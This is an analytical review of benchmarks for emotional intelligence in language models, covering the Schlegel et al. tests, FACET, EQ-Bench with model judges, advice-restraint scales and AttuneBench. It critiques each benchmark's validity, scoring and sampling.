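The most cited result came a year later, in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025). The researchers gave five tests to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times, in December 2024 and January 2025. The researchers compared the models' scores with those of people in the tests' original validation studies.

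| Test | What the test-taker chooses | Source of the key | Human sample | Human average | Model average (range) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STEM | The most effective action | Experts | 112 Australian students | 52% | 78% (75–83%) |
| STEU | The likeliest emotion, or its cause | Appraisal theory | 200 Australian students | 60% | 78% (72–85%) |
| GEMOK-Blends | Two emotions that fit a longer story | Theory and research on emotional cues | 180 online workers | 67% | 85% (80–90%) |
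| GECo Regulation | Two thoughts you would have | Helpful and unhelpful coping strategies | 149 students and university staff | 56% | 86% (78–92%) |
| GECo Management | What you would do for someone else | Conflict-management theory | 149 students and university staff | 45% | 75% (67–85%) |

Overall, the models averaged 81% and the people 56%. Every model beat the human average on every test. ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3 did best, at 84% each. The significance tests treated the 60 runs as 60 separate test-takers, although they were repeated runs of only six models. The gap between models and people is too large for this to explain.

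The two GECo tests may be unfair to people, because they ask what the test-taker would think or do. In one Regulation item, your boss complains that you neglected other work during a big project. Someone who honestly reports that they would blame themselves or resent the boss loses points, even if they know these reactions won't help. Schlegel and colleagues describe the models' instructions as asking for the correct option, so the people may have been reporting their habits while the models were showing what they knew. The Regulation test also gives half marks for one good choice out of two, so random guessing would average 50%, not far below the human score of 56%.

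Developers have since replaced all six models, so these scores only describe models from early 2025. Later work supports the same conclusion but adds little evidence. *Heartificial Intelligence* found that OpenAI's GPT-4o also scored higher than people typically do on the STEU. *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?*, published in October 2026, still cites the scores of 81% against 56% as the evidence on this question.

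### New test items written by ChatGPT-4

In the second part of the study, Schlegel and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write a new version of each test. They first gave it the correct answers to the items it had got wrong, then asked it for new scenarios, options and answer keys. They revised their prompts until the items had the right format. In five studies, 467 English-speaking adults took an original test and its new counterpart without knowing that a model had written one of them. The researchers used shorter versions for the STEM and STEU.

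Failing to find a difference between two tests doesn't show that they are the same, since the study may have been too small to detect one. The researchers therefore also ran equivalence tests, which check whether any difference is reliably smaller than a limit set in advance, here a fifth of a standard deviation for average scores. Difficulty passed, with people averaging 62% on the original tests and 63% on the new ones. But this is an average of differences that cancel out:

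| Test | Score on the original | Score on ChatGPT-4's version | Correlation between the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STEM (short) | 69% | 93% | 0.35 |
| STEU (short) | 63% | 62% | 0.42 |
| GEMOK-Blends | 68% | 47% | 0.27 |
| GECo Regulation | 54% | 65% | 0.74 |
| GECo Management | 54% | 49% | 0.42 |

The STEU was the only test whose two versions were about equally hard. ChatGPT-4's version of the STEM was so easy that it could hardly separate good test-takers from average ones.

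None of the other qualities passed an equivalence test. People sorted the new scenarios into slightly fewer groups, which suggests less variety, and rated them as slightly more realistic. Scores on the new tests were less closely related to scores on another test of emotional intelligence (0.24 against 0.32). The researchers stress that all these differences were small and state that no confidence interval went beyond a medium effect of 0.50, but the interval they report for internal consistency reaches 0.55.

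The old and new versions had an average correlation of 0.46, which is low for two versions of the same test, though the paper calls it strong. It is low partly because the tests are unreliable. The expected correlation between two tests of the same skill is at most the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For GECo Management, where Cronbach's alpha was 0.49 for the original and 0.43 for the new version, that limit is about 0.46, so the observed correlation of 0.42 is close to it. For GEMOK-Blends, the limit is about 0.50 and the observed correlation is only 0.27. These limits are rough because alpha can understate reliability. On the STEU, where alpha for the new version was 0.11, the observed correlation is well above the limit.

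To check whether ChatGPT-4 had just reworded the items it had seen, the researchers had 434 other people rate the similarity of 3,174 pairs of old and new scenarios on a seven-point scale. Of the 105 new scenarios, 92 scored below 5 against every original. The most similar pair, rated 6.7, were both about a colleague getting a promotion. The researchers conclude that ChatGPT-4 did not just paraphrase, which seems right. But two of the new STEU scenarios already name a feeling. In one, Chris feels "a wave of contentment" at his finished artwork, so choosing the matching emotion is closer to finding a synonym than to working out how Chris feels.

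### From a score to an ability

The models' training data may have included the answers. The supplement by MacCann and Roberts, which shows the correct STEU answers in bold, has been online for years. But the models' lead over people was smaller on the tests with public answer keys (26 points on the STEM and 18 on the STEU) than on the GECo tests (30 points on each), whose Regulation items are under copyright. This is some evidence against memorization, but it is not conclusive because the tests differ in many other ways.

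A related test of judgement in teamwork provides better evidence. Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024) chose it for *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* because its answer key was not public. Five chatbots picked the best and worst responses to 12 situations, with possible scores from −24 to 24. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4, compared with 14.2 for 276 applicants for pilot training, a group that tends to do well on such tests. Two other chatbots also beat the applicants, and two roughly matched them. High scores therefore don't require a memorised answer key, though memorisation may still have raised some of them.

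The human average of 56% is another weak point because many of the scores behind it came from students. In the second part of the study, the adults who took the original tests had an average age in the late thirties and scored 62%. Two of their tests were short versions, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the models still seem to lead a fairer sample by a smaller margin.

A harder objection is that the answer keys reward textbook knowledge. One STEU item names no one and simply asks what people feel when an unwanted situation becomes less likely or stops. That is close to the theory's definition of relief, so a model that has read about the theory can answer without reasoning about a person. Sensible answers can also be marked wrong. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) describes a study by Dalal and colleagues in which people rated the plausibility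 of some of the models' "wrong" STEU answers and found some of them reasonable. The same paper points out that the test reflects Western norms for showing emotion. Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for all five tests they used.

Finally, none of the tests requires a model to reply to someone. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) comes closer by rewording STEM items as requests for advice, so that a question about Alex's nerves before a presentation becomes "I'm feeling anxious about my upcoming presentation. What should I do?"

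Schlegel and colleagues answer some of these objections in advance. They regard writing new items as a stricter test than choosing answers, and they claim only that the models' responses are "consistent with accurate knowledge" of emotions. They say that cognitive empathy is a prerequisite for helping people, and that many uses don't require a model to feel anything. They also concede that real conversations are more ambiguous than test items. These points are reasonable, but they also suggest that a model could offer steadier support than people because it doesn't get tired or moody. Steady multiple-choice scores are weak evidence for that. In the teamwork study, two chatbots each chose the same option as the best response in one run and the worst in another.

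AlphaGalileo's press release about the study, *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?*, was less careful. In it, Marcello Mortillaro says the results reinforce the idea that models "have emotional knowledge and can reason about emotions". Katja Schlegel says the new tests were as reliable, clear and realistic as the originals, but the study did not establish equivalence on any of the three.

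### FACET: new items and open conversation

Lv and colleagues designed their test, FACET, to address several of these problems. Its items are new and include the open conversations in which GPT-5 did poorly. OpenAI's o3 drafted the first items and psychologists rewrote them. Claude Sonnet 4 then produced more than 800 candidate items from 228 of the rewritten ones, and the psychologists filtered and corrected the candidates.

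On the items with fixed answers, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 64.3% in Chinese and 57.4% in English. The lowest scores were 46.7% for GLM-4.5 in Chinese and 39.8% for Qwen3 in English. All nine models were worse at naming hidden emotions than openly expressed ones, and none got more than 38.3% of the hidden ones right in English. Scores varied most on judging how serious a suicide risk was, ranging from 33.9% to 77.2% in Chinese. Models tended to overestimate the danger, and some gave a raised risk rating to a person who was frustrated with work but looking forward to a holiday.

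These scores are far below 81%, but they don't show that the models are worse than the earlier study suggested, because the tests differ. For naming emotions, FACET has 62 labels instead of five options, and a model must match the experts' label exactly. In one item, Mary finds that her husband has been deleting his chats with an ex-girlfriend. He brushes off her questions, and she asks whether she should leave the two of them alone. The experts' answer is dissatisfaction or anger, so a model that chose jealousy, which is also on the list, would be marked wrong.

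People may not agree on such labels either. In *Granularity paradox*, five people labelled emotions using five different lists, and their agreement beyond chance was only 0.38 to 0.46. The FACET results compare the models with one another and not with people, so they don't show whether 57% is poor or close to what a careful person would score. Some newer tests avoid the problem by asking the person who had the feeling.

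The answers experts choose as correct for social situations can be just as debatable. In another item, you are the best man at a wedding and saw the groom behave promiscuously at his bachelor party. The bride, who is also a friend, asks whether you noticed anything. The correct answer, according to the key, is to advise postponing the wedding if her doubts persist. Suggesting that she talk to the groom is scored as wrong, though many thoughtful people would do that.

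Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the conversations. Its agreement with three psychologists (kappa 0.64) was slightly lower than GPT-5's (0.67), but the researchers chose Gemini because it agreed better with the psychologists on how natural a reply sounded (0.57 against 0.43). Gemini was also one of the nine models being tested. It judged without seeing the models' names and ranked itself seventh in English, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

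Lv and colleagues say that FACET has high validity because it separates models into distinct types, such as those better at naming emotions than at conversation. This is weak support, since a test of almost anything could sort nine models into types. Comparing FACET scores with established tests, or with the reactions of people who had talked to the models, would be more convincing. FACET also only partly matches the four-branch theory, because none of its ten tasks clearly measures using emotions to help thinking, the branch on which GPT-4 had scored below average.

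## EQ-Bench: an emotional intelligence benchmark scored by models

Samuel Paech released EQ-Bench in 2023 as a test with a fixed answer key. By 2026 it had become a contest in which models hold long conversations with simulated people, and other language models judge which did better. The tasks are now closer to real support, but the meaning of a score depends on how good the judges are.

### Rating the emotions in a dialogue

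In the first version of EQ-Bench, a model read a short dialogue involving conflict or tension and rated how strongly a character would feel each of four emotions at the end. GPT-4 wrote the dialogues for the 60 items. Rating intensity is harder than picking one emotion from a list, but a program can still mark the answers.

Suppose, in an invented item, that Nina learns her brother has sold their late mother's piano without asking her.

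| Emotion | Reference answer | Model's rating | Rating rescaled to total 10 | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hurt | 5 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Angry | 3 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Guilty | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Relieved | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The gaps add up to 4, and the score is 10 minus that total, or 6. A perfect answer scores 10, and an answer that shares no emotions with the reference scores −10. Random answers average about 0. Because of the rescaling, a model that answered 4, 4, 1 and 1 would also score 6, so this version measured only how strong the emotions were relative to each other.

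The second version had 171 items. According to EvalScope's *EQ-Bench*, a guide to running the test, that version's scoring formula is more lenient about small differences but still gives random answers a score of 0. The leniency makes sense because nobody can say whether Nina's hurt is a 5 or a 6.

Scores on the first version of EQ-Bench correlated at 0.97 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. MMLU scores therefore accounted for about 94% of the variation in EQ-Bench scores (0.97 squared). This is a serious problem for discriminant validity, because EQ-Bench added very little information about a model beyond its MMLU score.

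EQ-Bench's correlation with MMLU doesn't show whether it measures emotional understanding or reading comprehension. Understanding a tense conversation may take general intelligence, in which case a good test of it should track MMLU, but a test of reading comprehension would produce the same correlation. Almost any two tests will also correlate highly across a sample that runs from very weak models to very strong ones, because the strong models do better at almost everything.

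*Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024) found a lower rank correlation between EQ-Bench and MMLU, 0.72, among a smaller set of nine models. It also had 102 crowdworkers read first-person accounts of interpersonal dilemmas and choose the better of two models' replies. MMLU, a general exam, predicted the crowdworkers' ranking of the models better than EQ-Bench did, with a correlation of 0.65 compared with 0.38. Nine models are too few to be sure which benchmark predicts better, but the result doesn't support the idea that EQ-Bench captured something about emotional skill that MMLU missed.

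### Role-play with a model judge

Version 3, released in 2025, dropped the answer key. The *EQ-Bench* page on LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, reports 45 scenarios, most of them with pre-written prompts spread over three turns. In the role-plays, the model faces a situation such as a parenting problem or a dispute at work, and must describe what it and the others are thinking and feeling before it replies. In the analysis tasks, it reads a transcript and explains what is going on between the people. In scenarios with pre-written prompts, the model gets the same next message whether its reply was tactless or kind.

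Claude Sonnet 3.7 judged the results in two ways. It marked each scenario against a list of criteria, and the marks became a score out of 100. It also compared two models' transcripts of the same scenario. According to EQ-Bench's documentation, marking costs about $1.50 per run and comparing costs $10 to $20, but comparisons separate the models much better, especially near the top.

The comparisons covered eight qualities, including demonstrated empathy, depth of insight, social dexterity, and whether the reply validated or challenged the person appropriately. The leaderboard also shows ratings for traits such as warmth and moralising, but according to EQ-Bench, these don't count towards the ranking.

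To stop the judge from favouring long answers, the program cuts transcripts short before comparing them. This is crude, since the cut may remove the best or worst part of a reply. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard based on real users' votes that instead leaves replies whole and adjusts the rankings statistically for length and formatting.

### From pairwise verdicts to Elo scores

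Thousands of verdicts of the form "A was better than B" have to become one ranking. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a positive number called its strength:

probability that A beats B = A's strength / (A's strength + B's strength)

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 comparisons, and B beats C in 60 of 100. A is then 1.5 times as strong as B, and B is 1.5 times as strong as C, so A is 2.25 times as strong as C. The model predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time (2.25/3.25), even if the judge has never compared them. Real results never fit together this neatly, so a computer finds the strengths that make the whole set of verdicts most probable.

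Elo scores, which come from chess, are the same strengths on a more convenient scale:

Elo score = 400 × log₁₀(strength) + a constant

The constant is arbitrary, so only the gap between two scores is meaningful. A strength ratio of 1.5 corresponds to a gap of about 70 points.

Version 4, released in 2026, uses up to 120 simulated people, conversations of 16 turns, and three model judges. On 24 October 2026 its top two models stood at 1364.9 and 1339.5, a gap of 25.4 points. The higher model's expected win rate is therefore:

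1 / (1 + 10^(−25.4/400)) = 0.54

With a gap of 25 points, the leader would be expected to win about 54 of every 100 comparisons the judges made between the two models. This lead is small and may not be real. The sample output in EQ-Bench's documentation for version 3 shows two Mistral models at 1273 and 1127, each with a 95% confidence interval of about 36 points either way. If the intervals in version 4 were as wide, chance could easily produce a 25-point gap, but longer conversations with more people may well have made them narrower.

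A win rate calculated from Elo scores can also differ from the share of conversations a model won, because some systems give extra weight to clear wins. Zhao and colleagues counted a strong preference as three wins, so a model that won 30 comparisons clearly and lost 70 narrowly would have 90 wins to its opponent's 70 and would rank higher. Version 3 of EQ-Bench also took the margin of victory into account.

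Elo scores also can't represent circular preferences, a limitation that matters more for empathy than for chess. Suppose a judge prefers model A's warmth to model B's bluntness, B's bluntness to model C's caution, and C's caution to A's warmth, each 60% of the time. Each model wins half its comparisons, so all three get the same Elo score, even though the judge has a clear preference in every pair.

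### Checks on the judges

EQ-Bench's documentation for version 3 mentions repeatability experiments and an analysis of judge bias, and lists reliance on a single judge as a limitation. An older page, EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs*, reports whether judges overrated their own creative writing or that of models from the same developer, but warns that the samples were small. Version 4 has three judges but no validation against human ratings.

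The study by Zhao and colleagues shows why a panel is an improvement on a single judge. They had 20 models answer 100 dilemmas and judge one another's replies. Each judge saw every pair of replies twice, with the order reversed the second time. On average, judges chose the same reply both times in 49.2% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. Many favoured a reply because of its position. Twelve of the 20 also rated their own replies more highly than the panel did. With a majority vote of all 20 judges, consistency rose to 75.3%.

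The panel's ranking of the nine models that people had also judged had a correlation of about 0.9 with the people's ranking. This is the best evidence here that a test like version 4 could work without human raters. But it comes from single replies by models from 2024, and a few individual judges matched people about as well as the panel did. In RP-Bench, a small community project on role-play, however, every method of using model judges to rank 20 models had a slightly negative correlation with the ranking from 338 voters, between −0.31 and −0.07. Those voters may have cared more about being entertained than about emotional skill. Still, a panel that agrees with people on one task may not agree with them on another, so version 4 would need its own comparison with human judgements.

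Zhao and colleagues also looked through 1,000 of the judges' explanations and found that the judges tended to favour replies that were actionable, clear and well structured. Those are good qualities in a plan, but a person may just want someone to listen.

### The case for doing without human ratings

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* that human ratings are the wrong standard for judging emotional support. Raters agree poorly on the quality of a conversation, with a correlation of about 0.45 at best. Their identity and culture affect their ratings, and they tend to reward length and fluency. The researchers also report that only about 5% of human evaluations in language research are repeatable. A test that closely matched such ratings would have the same faults.

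They therefore tried to build a test that could be trusted on other grounds. They wrote nine scales by hand, covering qualities such as naming the user's feelings accurately and knowing when not to give advice. GPT-5.5 played a person in difficulty in three-turn conversations with 49 models from eight families, released over 24 months. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the conversations, and judges from four other families scored a sample of 297. In place of a comparison with human ratings, the researchers offer three "certificates":

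- Reliability. The five judge families ranked the models similarly, with an alpha of 0.91.
- Replication. The main findings also appeared with judges other than Claude. The individual judges' rankings had correlations of 0.47 to 0.63, and the figure for the five together was about 0.84.
- Historical calibration. Five older OpenAI judges, from April 2024 to April 2025, agreed with Claude to a degree that depended on how capable they were, with no sudden jump for judges trained at about the same time.

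The first two checks rely on the same five judges, as the researchers acknowledge, so they are only partly independent. A further check is more informative because it had correct answers to compare against. The researchers scored artificial models with known traits and got the result theory predicted in 13 of 16 cases.

Claude also proposed new scales for the test, and the program accepted a change only if it raised the product of four numbers: how well the test separated models, how stable its scores were, how well they carried over to new scenarios, and how little the scales overlapped. Because the numbers are multiplied, a proposal can't make up for a zero on one by doing well on the others. But none of the four measures whether a person would feel supported, so a scale that simply counted words might do well on all of them.

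### The fall in advice restraint

Between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the score for restraint in giving advice fell by 2.44 points on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 3.17). The total score fell by only 0.32, mostly because restraint is one of nine equally weighted scales, so that drop lowers the average by just 0.27. GPT-5 also improved on two other scales, including how well it recalled what the user had said earlier. A company comparing the two models for a counselling product by total score would have seen almost no change.

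This was by far the largest fall in the 26 steps from one model generation to the next. The second largest was 0.47 points, between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. GPT-5.4 later regained 1.71 points.

The researchers then repeated the scenarios with an added instruction to listen and validate unless the user asked for advice. With Claude as the judge, GPT-5's score rose by 3.46 points to 9.32, higher than GPT-4.1 had scored without the instruction, while GPT-4.1's score hardly changed. GPT-5 could therefore listen without offering solutions, but did not do so by default. The researchers suspect that training models to be helpful had taught GPT-5 to solve problems when it should have listened. The gain was less than half as large when GPT-5.4 (1.67 points) or GLM-5 (1.50 points) was the judge.

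This finding is more convincing than the test's overall rankings because part of the evidence doesn't depend on a judge's taste. In a separate count based on the wording of replies, GPT-5 gave unsolicited advice about 1.9 times as often as GPT-4.1. The finding also fits the anniversary-dinner conversation from the study by Lv and colleagues, in which GPT-5 quickly turned to advice.

Huang and colleagues go too far in calling restraint the "universal" weak point of leading models. Restraint had the lowest average score of any scale, 8.28, but was the weakest in only 18 of 36 combinations of model and task. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 9.17 for restraint but 7.95 for matching the user's emotional tone.

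They also conclude that restraint depends on a model's generation, not its size. Among 15 Qwen models, emotional support scores had a correlation of 0.80 with generation and 0.57 with the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. But newer models are usually more capable overall, so this result separates emotional skill from general ability no better than the first EQ-Bench did.

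Even a reliable count of unsolicited advice doesn't show how much restraint is good. The simulated people were models following scenarios that other models had written. Some real people who describe a problem without asking for advice would be glad to get it, and only real people can say whether they would welcome it.

### Agreement between judges and agreement with people

The researchers made one comparison with human ratings, applying their scales to 74 real conversations from ESConv, a collection in which one person seeks emotional support and another gives it. Claude's scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.85 with those of three other judges. The judges' combined scores correlated at only about 0.40 with the participants' own ratings, which were available for about 65 conversations. Many participants gave the top mark, and a different statistic that corrects for such ties gives 0.15, although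 it usually gives lower values.

Huang and colleagues point out that 0.40 is close to the 0.45 at which human raters agree with one another. But the human ceiling for matching one person's ratings is the square root of 0.45, about 0.67, and the judges fell well short of it. The participants were not rating the same nine qualities, which may explain part of the shortfall but also makes the comparison weak evidence for the scales.

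Low agreement between individuals does not rule out reliable human ratings, because averaging several people's scores increases reliability. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of ten raters who agree at 0.45 has a reliability of 0.89. The researchers' worry about shared human biases is harder to answer, because averaging does not remove them.

The same worry applies to model judges. A judge's score can be treated as the sum of three parts: the real quality of the reply, a bias that all the judges share, and noise specific to that judge. If quality accounts for 16% of the variation in scores, shared bias for 64% and noise for 20%, any two judges will have a correlation of 0.80, but each will have a correlation of only 0.40 with quality. Averaging five judges removes most of the noise but none of the shared bias, so the correlation with quality rises only to 0.44. These numbers are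 invented to resemble the ESConv results, which other splits could also produce. High agreement between judges therefore doesn't show that they are right, because a shared bias can also produce it.

The judges are likely to share biases because developers train their models on much of the same text and often on similar human preferences. Many model judges also favour text written by models. Using judges from five companies reduces the influence of biases specific to one company's models, but it can't remove a preference that all the judges share.

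One of the nine scales, meant to measure how badly a model contradicted its own earlier character, shows how such an error could go unnoticed. Claude gave a score of 8 or more in 222 conversations, and GPT-5.4 gave less than 3 in 218 of those. The judges most likely read the scale in opposite directions because the instructions didn't make clear whether 10 meant a lot of contradiction or none. The researchers noticed the problem because the judges disagreed, and dropped the scale from their main results. They could have missed it if both judges had read the scale backwards, because the scores would then have agreed almost perfectly.

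Repeating the test with the same judge would not have revealed the problem either. In the researchers' data, scores varied by about 0.1 points between two runs of Claude and by 1.4 points between different judges. A score can therefore be highly repeatable and still depend mostly on which model gave it. This is a reason to prefer version 4's three judges to version 3's one, and not to read much into repeatability alone.

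Huang and colleagues accept that their certificates don't replace a comparison with people. They say a first comparison would need at least 30 conversations, each rated on the same scales by three or more people, one of them with mental-health training. That comes to at least 90 sets of ratings, which is few compared with the roughly 17,800 conversations their model judges scored, but the researchers have not committed to collecting them.

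## AttuneBench and voice tests: whose label of an emotion counts

The simulated people in EQ-Bench can't report how a reply made them feel. AttuneBench, released in May 2026, uses conversations with real people and treats their own reports as the right answers. *Introducing AttuneBench*, by Pareto, one of the two groups that built the test, argues that emotional intelligence is hard to measure because it is "private knowledge". Only the participant knows what they felt and what kind of reply they wanted.

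An observer's label records how someone comes across, which may differ from what they felt. Suppose a man writes that he is fine about his divorce. Five readers agree that he sounds sad, but he reports feeling relieved. His report is better evidence of what he felt, but if nothing in his message hints at relief, a test that uses his report as the correct answer will penalize a model for missing something no reader could have known. A model could work out the readers' label from the message, but that label may be wrong. Self-reports can be wrong too, because people forget what they felt, lack a word for it or don't want to admit it.

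### How AttuneBench works

Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *AttuneBench*, recruited 11 native English speakers in the United States. Six reported no mental-health diagnosis and five reported at least one. Between them they held 200 typed conversations with chatbots, on randomly assigned topics such as debt, pets and breakups. Each conversation had at least five exchanges with one of eight models, and participants didn't know which. For each conversation, they:

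1. rated their mood beforehand on a standard questionnaire of 20 words, such as "proud", "nervous" and "hostile"
2. tagged the points where their mood shifted or a feeling was strong, using the same 20 words and an intensity from 1 to 7
3. rated their mood again afterwards, and answered questions about what they had wanted and how well the model had done
4. answered at least ten yes/no questions about each of the model's replies, once for what the reply did and once for what they would have preferred
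5. read a second reply, which the model wrote after receiving those preferences, and then wrote their own ideal reply
6. compared the three replies in pairs.

One of the yes/no questions is "Did the model try to guide or direct you?" A participant could record that it did and that they wished it hadn't.

The researchers then tested 11 newer models. Each one read the conversations turn by turn, without seeing later messages, and predicted the participant's answers.

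For emotion tags, the main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's tags that are right) and recall (the share of the participant's tags that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One participant had read that couples who start dating young are more likely to divorce, and wrote that "it scared me because that's me and my boyfriend". Suppose the participant tagged "scared" and "upset", and a model predicted "afraid", "nervous" and "upset". Precision is 1/3 and recall is 1/2, so F1 is 0.4. The model gets no credit for "afraid", although "afraid" means almost the same as "scared". A second score gives partial credit for similar feelings, based on how pleasant and how energetic each one is.

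Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs among the three replies that the model puts in the same order as the participant, and guessing gives 0.5. Kendall's tau compares the whole rankings and runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical), with 0 meaning no relation.

The composite score is out of 100. Emotion tags count for 24%, and predictions about the conversation as a whole count for 27%. The other 49% is the average accuracy on three tasks: identifying what each reply did, what the participant would have preferred, and how they ranked the replies.

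### Results for 11 models

| Model | Composite | Pairwise accuracy | Kendall's tau | Accuracy on preferred behaviour | F1 for emotion tags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.3 | 0.637 | 0.301 | 0.774 | 0.138 |
| GPT-5.5 | 53.7 | 0.538 | 0.024 | 0.821 | 0.141 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 53.6 | 0.646 | 0.338 | 0.767 | 0.140 |
| MiMo v2 Pro | 53.6 | 0.598 | 0.213 | 0.797 | 0.138 |
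| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.9 | 0.503 | −0.015 | 0.818 | 0.133 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.8 | 0.560 | 0.124 | 0.802 | 0.136 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 52.2 | 0.450 | −0.127 | 0.817 | 0.106 |
| Mistral Large | 51.8 | 0.517 | 0.029 | 0.827 | 0.137 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3 | 0.512 | −0.030 | 0.791 | 0.138 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.2 | 0.470 | −0.135 | 0.799 | 0.138 |
| Grok 4 | 50.1 | 0.461 | −0.125 | 0.779 | 0.135 |

The models differed little in how well they tagged emotions. Ten of the 11 had an F1 between 0.133 and 0.141, and the differences across all 11 were not statistically significant. They differed much more in how they ranked replies. Five models had a negative tau, which the researchers interpret as ranking replies against participants' preferences. That interpretation fits GPT-5.4, Qwen and Grok, but Gemini and Sonnet were so close to zero that their rankings were about what guessing would produce.

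Every model was better at predicting what a reply had done than what the participant would have preferred, by 3.0 to 7.6 percentage points. For example, a model can identify advice in a reply but fail to predict whether the person wanted it. Accuracies near 80% on preferences are less impressive than they look. AttuneBench's *Leaderboard* puts chance at about 50%, but a model might score well above that by giving the same sensible answers for everyone, because most people want a reply to acknowledge their feelings and few want it to repeat old advice.

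Some skills affect the composite score far more than others. Based on the published averages, emotion tags add between 4.4 and 4.9 points to each model's total, and the best and worst models on this part differ by only about 0.6 points. For ordering replies, the gap is about 3.2 points. Lubrano and colleagues justify the low weight for emotion tags partly by saying that the tags did little to separate the models, which suggests that the results influenced the formula. Different weights could produce a different winner. Qwen was best at predicting how participants would rate the original chatbot on the four branches of emotional intelligence, and Opus 4.7 was second from last.

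### Whether the skills are independent

Lubrano and colleagues conclude that the skills are largely independent. Opus 4.7 was best at ordering replies but worst at predicting preferred behaviour, while Mistral Large was best at predicting preferred behaviour and close to chance at ordering replies. Across all 2,200 combinations of model and conversation, pairwise accuracy had a correlation of −0.10 with accuracy on preferred behaviour and −0.04 with the partial-credit score for emotions. Closely related measures were more strongly correlated. The correlation between the two emotion scores, for example, was 0.61.

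These low correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Each score comes from a single conversation, usually of five or six exchanges, so it is noisy, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. Comparing the models' overall averages reduces the noise but leaves only 11 data points. Across those averages, the correlation between ordering replies and predicting preferred behaviour is −0.36, which is compatible with no relation. Emotion F1 hardly varied between models, so it couldn't have tracked any other skill closely.

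The results show that one ranking can't stand in for the others, as Lv and colleagues also found with FACET. It is still unclear whether the underlying abilities are separate. Giving each model two comparable sets of conversations would help, because it would show how well each score on one set correlates with the same score on the other.

### Participants' own drafts

Participants compared three replies, including one they had just written as the ideal reply. They probably often preferred their own, so a model could beat chance by recognising which reply a person had typed, without understanding what that person wanted.

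The effect could be large. If participants always put their own draft first, a model that always ranked that draft first and guessed the order of the other two would have a pairwise accuracy of 0.83. A model that always put the human draft last, perhaps because it preferred polished prose, would score 0.17. Lubrano and colleagues don't report how often participants ranked their own draft first, so nobody can tell how much of the range from 0.450 to 0.646 comes from this effect.

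Opus 4.6, one of the two best models at ordering replies, was also the only model that slightly preferred participants' drafts to its own, which fits this explanation. Scoring only the comparison between the two machine-written replies would remove the problem.

### Eleven people and their self-reports

Three participants supplied 128 of the 200 conversations, while two supplied five between them. Opus 4.7's pairwise accuracy ranged from 0.542 to 0.775 across participants. Leaving out the participant with the highest figure, who contributed 37 conversations, would lower its average from 0.646 to about 0.62. The size of the lead therefore depends on one person, but the lead itself doesn't, since an Opus model came first for seven of the 11 participants. Most of the replies also come from GPT-4o mini, an old and fairly weak model used in 119 of the conversations.

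The small sample matters more for the most alarming result. The partial-credit score for emotions averaged 0.310 for participants without a diagnosis and 0.202 for those with one. Pareto calls this worrying because models would be misreading the people most at risk. But the comparison is between six people and five, and the two groups may have used the tags differently for reasons unrelated to any diagnosis. Although all 11 models showed the gap, they read the same conversations, so their results are not independent confirmations.

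The questionnaire also limited what participants could report. Its 20 words include "scared" and "afraid" but not "sad", "lonely" or "relieved". Some participants told the researchers that they had described past events as if they were happening now, so their tags may not match what they felt as they typed.

In a small pilot of how well people do the same task, three annotators read seven of the conversations and predicted the participants' answers. Their pairwise accuracies were 0.500, 0.631 and 0.722, compared with an average of 0.542 for the models on those conversations. The annotators hardly agreed on which reply the participant would prefer, with kappas from −0.02 to 0.23. Their F1 for emotion tags was between 0.168 and 0.192, higher than any model's average on the full test but still very low. The models' poor scores on emotion tags are therefore partly due to the task, since many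 of the reported feelings may have been barely evident in the text.

One annotator happened to have been the participant in one of the seven conversations. Asked again weeks later, this person gave the same answer for 80.5% of their yes/no preferences and put 60.0% of the pairs of replies in the same order. They also gave a different rating for how well the chatbot had met their needs. One conversation is far too little to set a human ceiling, but it suggests that a perfect score is out of reach, because a person's own report can change even if it is the best evidence of what they felt.

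### Labels for faces and voices

AttuneBench uses only text, which leaves out tone of voice and facial expression. Tests that include them rarely ask the people recorded what they felt. The label is usually either the emotion an actor was told to portray or the emotion listeners or viewers thought they recognised. *EmoNet-Voice*, a collection of labelled speech, criticises earlier collections for relying on acted portrayals. It uses synthetic voices and expert verification, which avoids bad acting but means no speaker can report what they felt.

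The classic objection to such labels comes from a 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues. They examined the common belief that each of six emotions (anger, sadness, happiness, disgust, fear and surprise) has its own facial expression. According to Child Emotion Lab's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* (2019), they reviewed more than 1,000 published findings and concluded that typical studies miss how much expressions vary in real life. A scowl can express different emotions in different situations. According to Technology Networks' *Facial Expression Analysis Tells Us Little About Emotion*, they argue that software that tracks job applicants' faces might detect that a face moved, but not what the movement meant.

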